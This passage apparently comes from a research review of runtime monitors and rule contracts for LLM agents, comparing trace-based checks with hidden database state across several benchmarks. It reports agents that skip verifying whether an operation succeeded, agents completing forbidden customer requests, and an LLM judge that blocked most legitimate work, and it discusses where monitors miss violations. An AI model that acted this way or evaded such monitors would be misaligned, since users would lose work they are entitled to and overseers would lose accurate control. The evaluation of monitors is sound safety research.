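The fifteen open-weight models that Zhu and colleagues tested often didn't check whether an operation had taken effect after an ambiguous message. In 235 of the 310 runs where the message appeared, the agent neither successfully queried the relevant state nor successfully retried the operation. The models completed 67 of 180 runs when the operation had taken effect and 14 of 180 when it hadn't, compared with 70 of 180 matched runs without the message. An agent that carries on without checking is right in the first case and wrong in the second, so a correct final state is weak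 evidence that the agent verified anything. These breakdowns are exploratory, but the gap between 67 and 14 is large.

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) grades 555 customer-service tasks on both the recorded calls and the final database, which the agent never sees directly. In one run, the agent's reply, its calls and their order all passed, but the database showed a loyalty balance of 310 points instead of 155 because a $15.50 checkout had gone through twice. The database changes only through tools, so the second checkout was presumably in the trace too, and a rule allowing one checkout per order would have caught it. The example is therefore better evidence of incomplete rules than of hidden state.

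*CRM-Agent-Bench* reports 650 runs, across 16 systems, that passed the check on the agent's reply but failed the full set of checks. On tasks with explicit policy limits, 91.2% of runs did nothing forbidden, but only 66.8% also met all the other requirements. An agent can satisfy "never do x" by doing nothing, so a monitor that checks only prohibitions can't show that the agent did the job.

Of the four monitor studies, Xiao and colleagues' comes closest to comparing verdicts with the environment's state. They checked 4,464 recorded runs from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench that scores the final database. Claude 3.7, an older model, reached the correct database in all four attempts on 25–60% of tasks, depending on the domain, but it broke a rule in at least one of those attempts on every task. Much of this gap comes from a rule that forbids the agent to write to the customer and call a tool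 in the same turn. Without that rule, the share of tasks with four correct, rule-abiding attempts rises from zero to 59%, 26% and 19% in the three domains.

The rules are about procedure, so a correct database doesn't make these verdicts wrong. Xiao and colleagues included only the 37 rules they could decide from tool names, arguments and call order. They left out the rules that need facts from the database, and a comparison with hidden state would have to test those rules.

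They also tested their contracts on 5,435 runs that SOPBench, a benchmark of standard operating procedures, had recorded as unsafe. The contracts caught 75.1%. Correcting the monitor's value for its most influential proposition, whether the agent's final action had succeeded, raised this only to 75.4%. They attribute the misses to rules nobody had written. That is convincing for SOPBench, where the trace already records whether calls succeeded, but it can't be carried over to a bucket that other people open and close.

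None of these works tests a temporal monitor against state that changes without an event. The Gaia2 simulator from the first section could support such a test, because it already schedules and logs changes that the agent isn't told about. The test would run a monitor on only the part of the log the agent could see, then compare its verdicts with those from the full log.

### The developers' case for rules about calls

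Developers of these monitors can reasonably reply that they don't need to know everything about the world. Elkoussy and Perez give the example of a medical triage agent that skips a required check for contraindications. The agent has made a mistake even if its recommendation is right, and the trace is enough to prove it. Rules like this concern what the agent controls, so developers can also see from a violation what to fix.

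In live tests on SOPBench, an unguarded agent handled only 32% of the forbidden tasks correctly. ContrAgent raised this to 98%, while success on permitted tasks barely changed, from 91% to 90%. Putting the procedures in the prompt instead gave 94% on forbidden tasks, but success on permitted tasks fell to 64%. A second language model that judged every call also reached 98% on forbidden tasks, but it blocked most legitimate work, so only 24% of permitted tasks succeeded. ContrAgent's checks always give the same verdict for the same trace, and they took 0.16 milliseconds per call in the AgentDojo replay.

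Agent-C shows a similar pattern. On 17 retail tasks in which the customer tried to get something the policy forbids, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the harmful request in 29.4% of runs without Agent-C and in none with it. Success on ordinary retail tasks rose from 76.5% to 80.5% with Agent-C. On airline tasks, all runs with Agent-C followed the rules but only 43.5% also completed the task, so compliance did not guarantee success.

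Even the coarse rules of Kekatos and colleagues raised an alarm before the final harmful call in 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks. The rules also flagged 29.3% of benign runs, so the researchers recommend using them to choose which runs a person should review and advise against using them to block calls.

Enforcement can also do harm. In the AgentLTL experiments, blocking with a warning raised Gemma-4-31B's compliance score from 0.789 to 0.961 but slightly lowered the scores of two models that had started with the highest scores. Ending the run after repeated violations was the worst setting for three of the seven models. (The paper's text gives four, but its table shows three.) Elkoussy and Perez also warn that stopping a transaction halfway can leave a real system in an inconsistent state.

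The rules that restrain an agent can also be used to train it. Elkoussy and Perez used the compliance score as part of the reward when fine-tuning a small model, Qwen3-4B. Its accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 13.4% to 57.2% and its compliance score from 0.562 to 0.775, while the average number of tool calls per run fell from 50.5 to 9.1. Elkoussy and Perez leave open whether these gains carry over to real environments, since the benchmark uses artificial arithmetic tools with fixed behaviour.

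This is a strong case for using such monitors, and it doesn't depend on any claim about hidden state. But Kamath and colleagues drop the qualification when they describe Agent-C as achieving "perfect safety (100% conformance, 0% harm)". Their method and tests support only the narrower claim that the agent made no call the specification forbids when nobody else could change the state after it was read.
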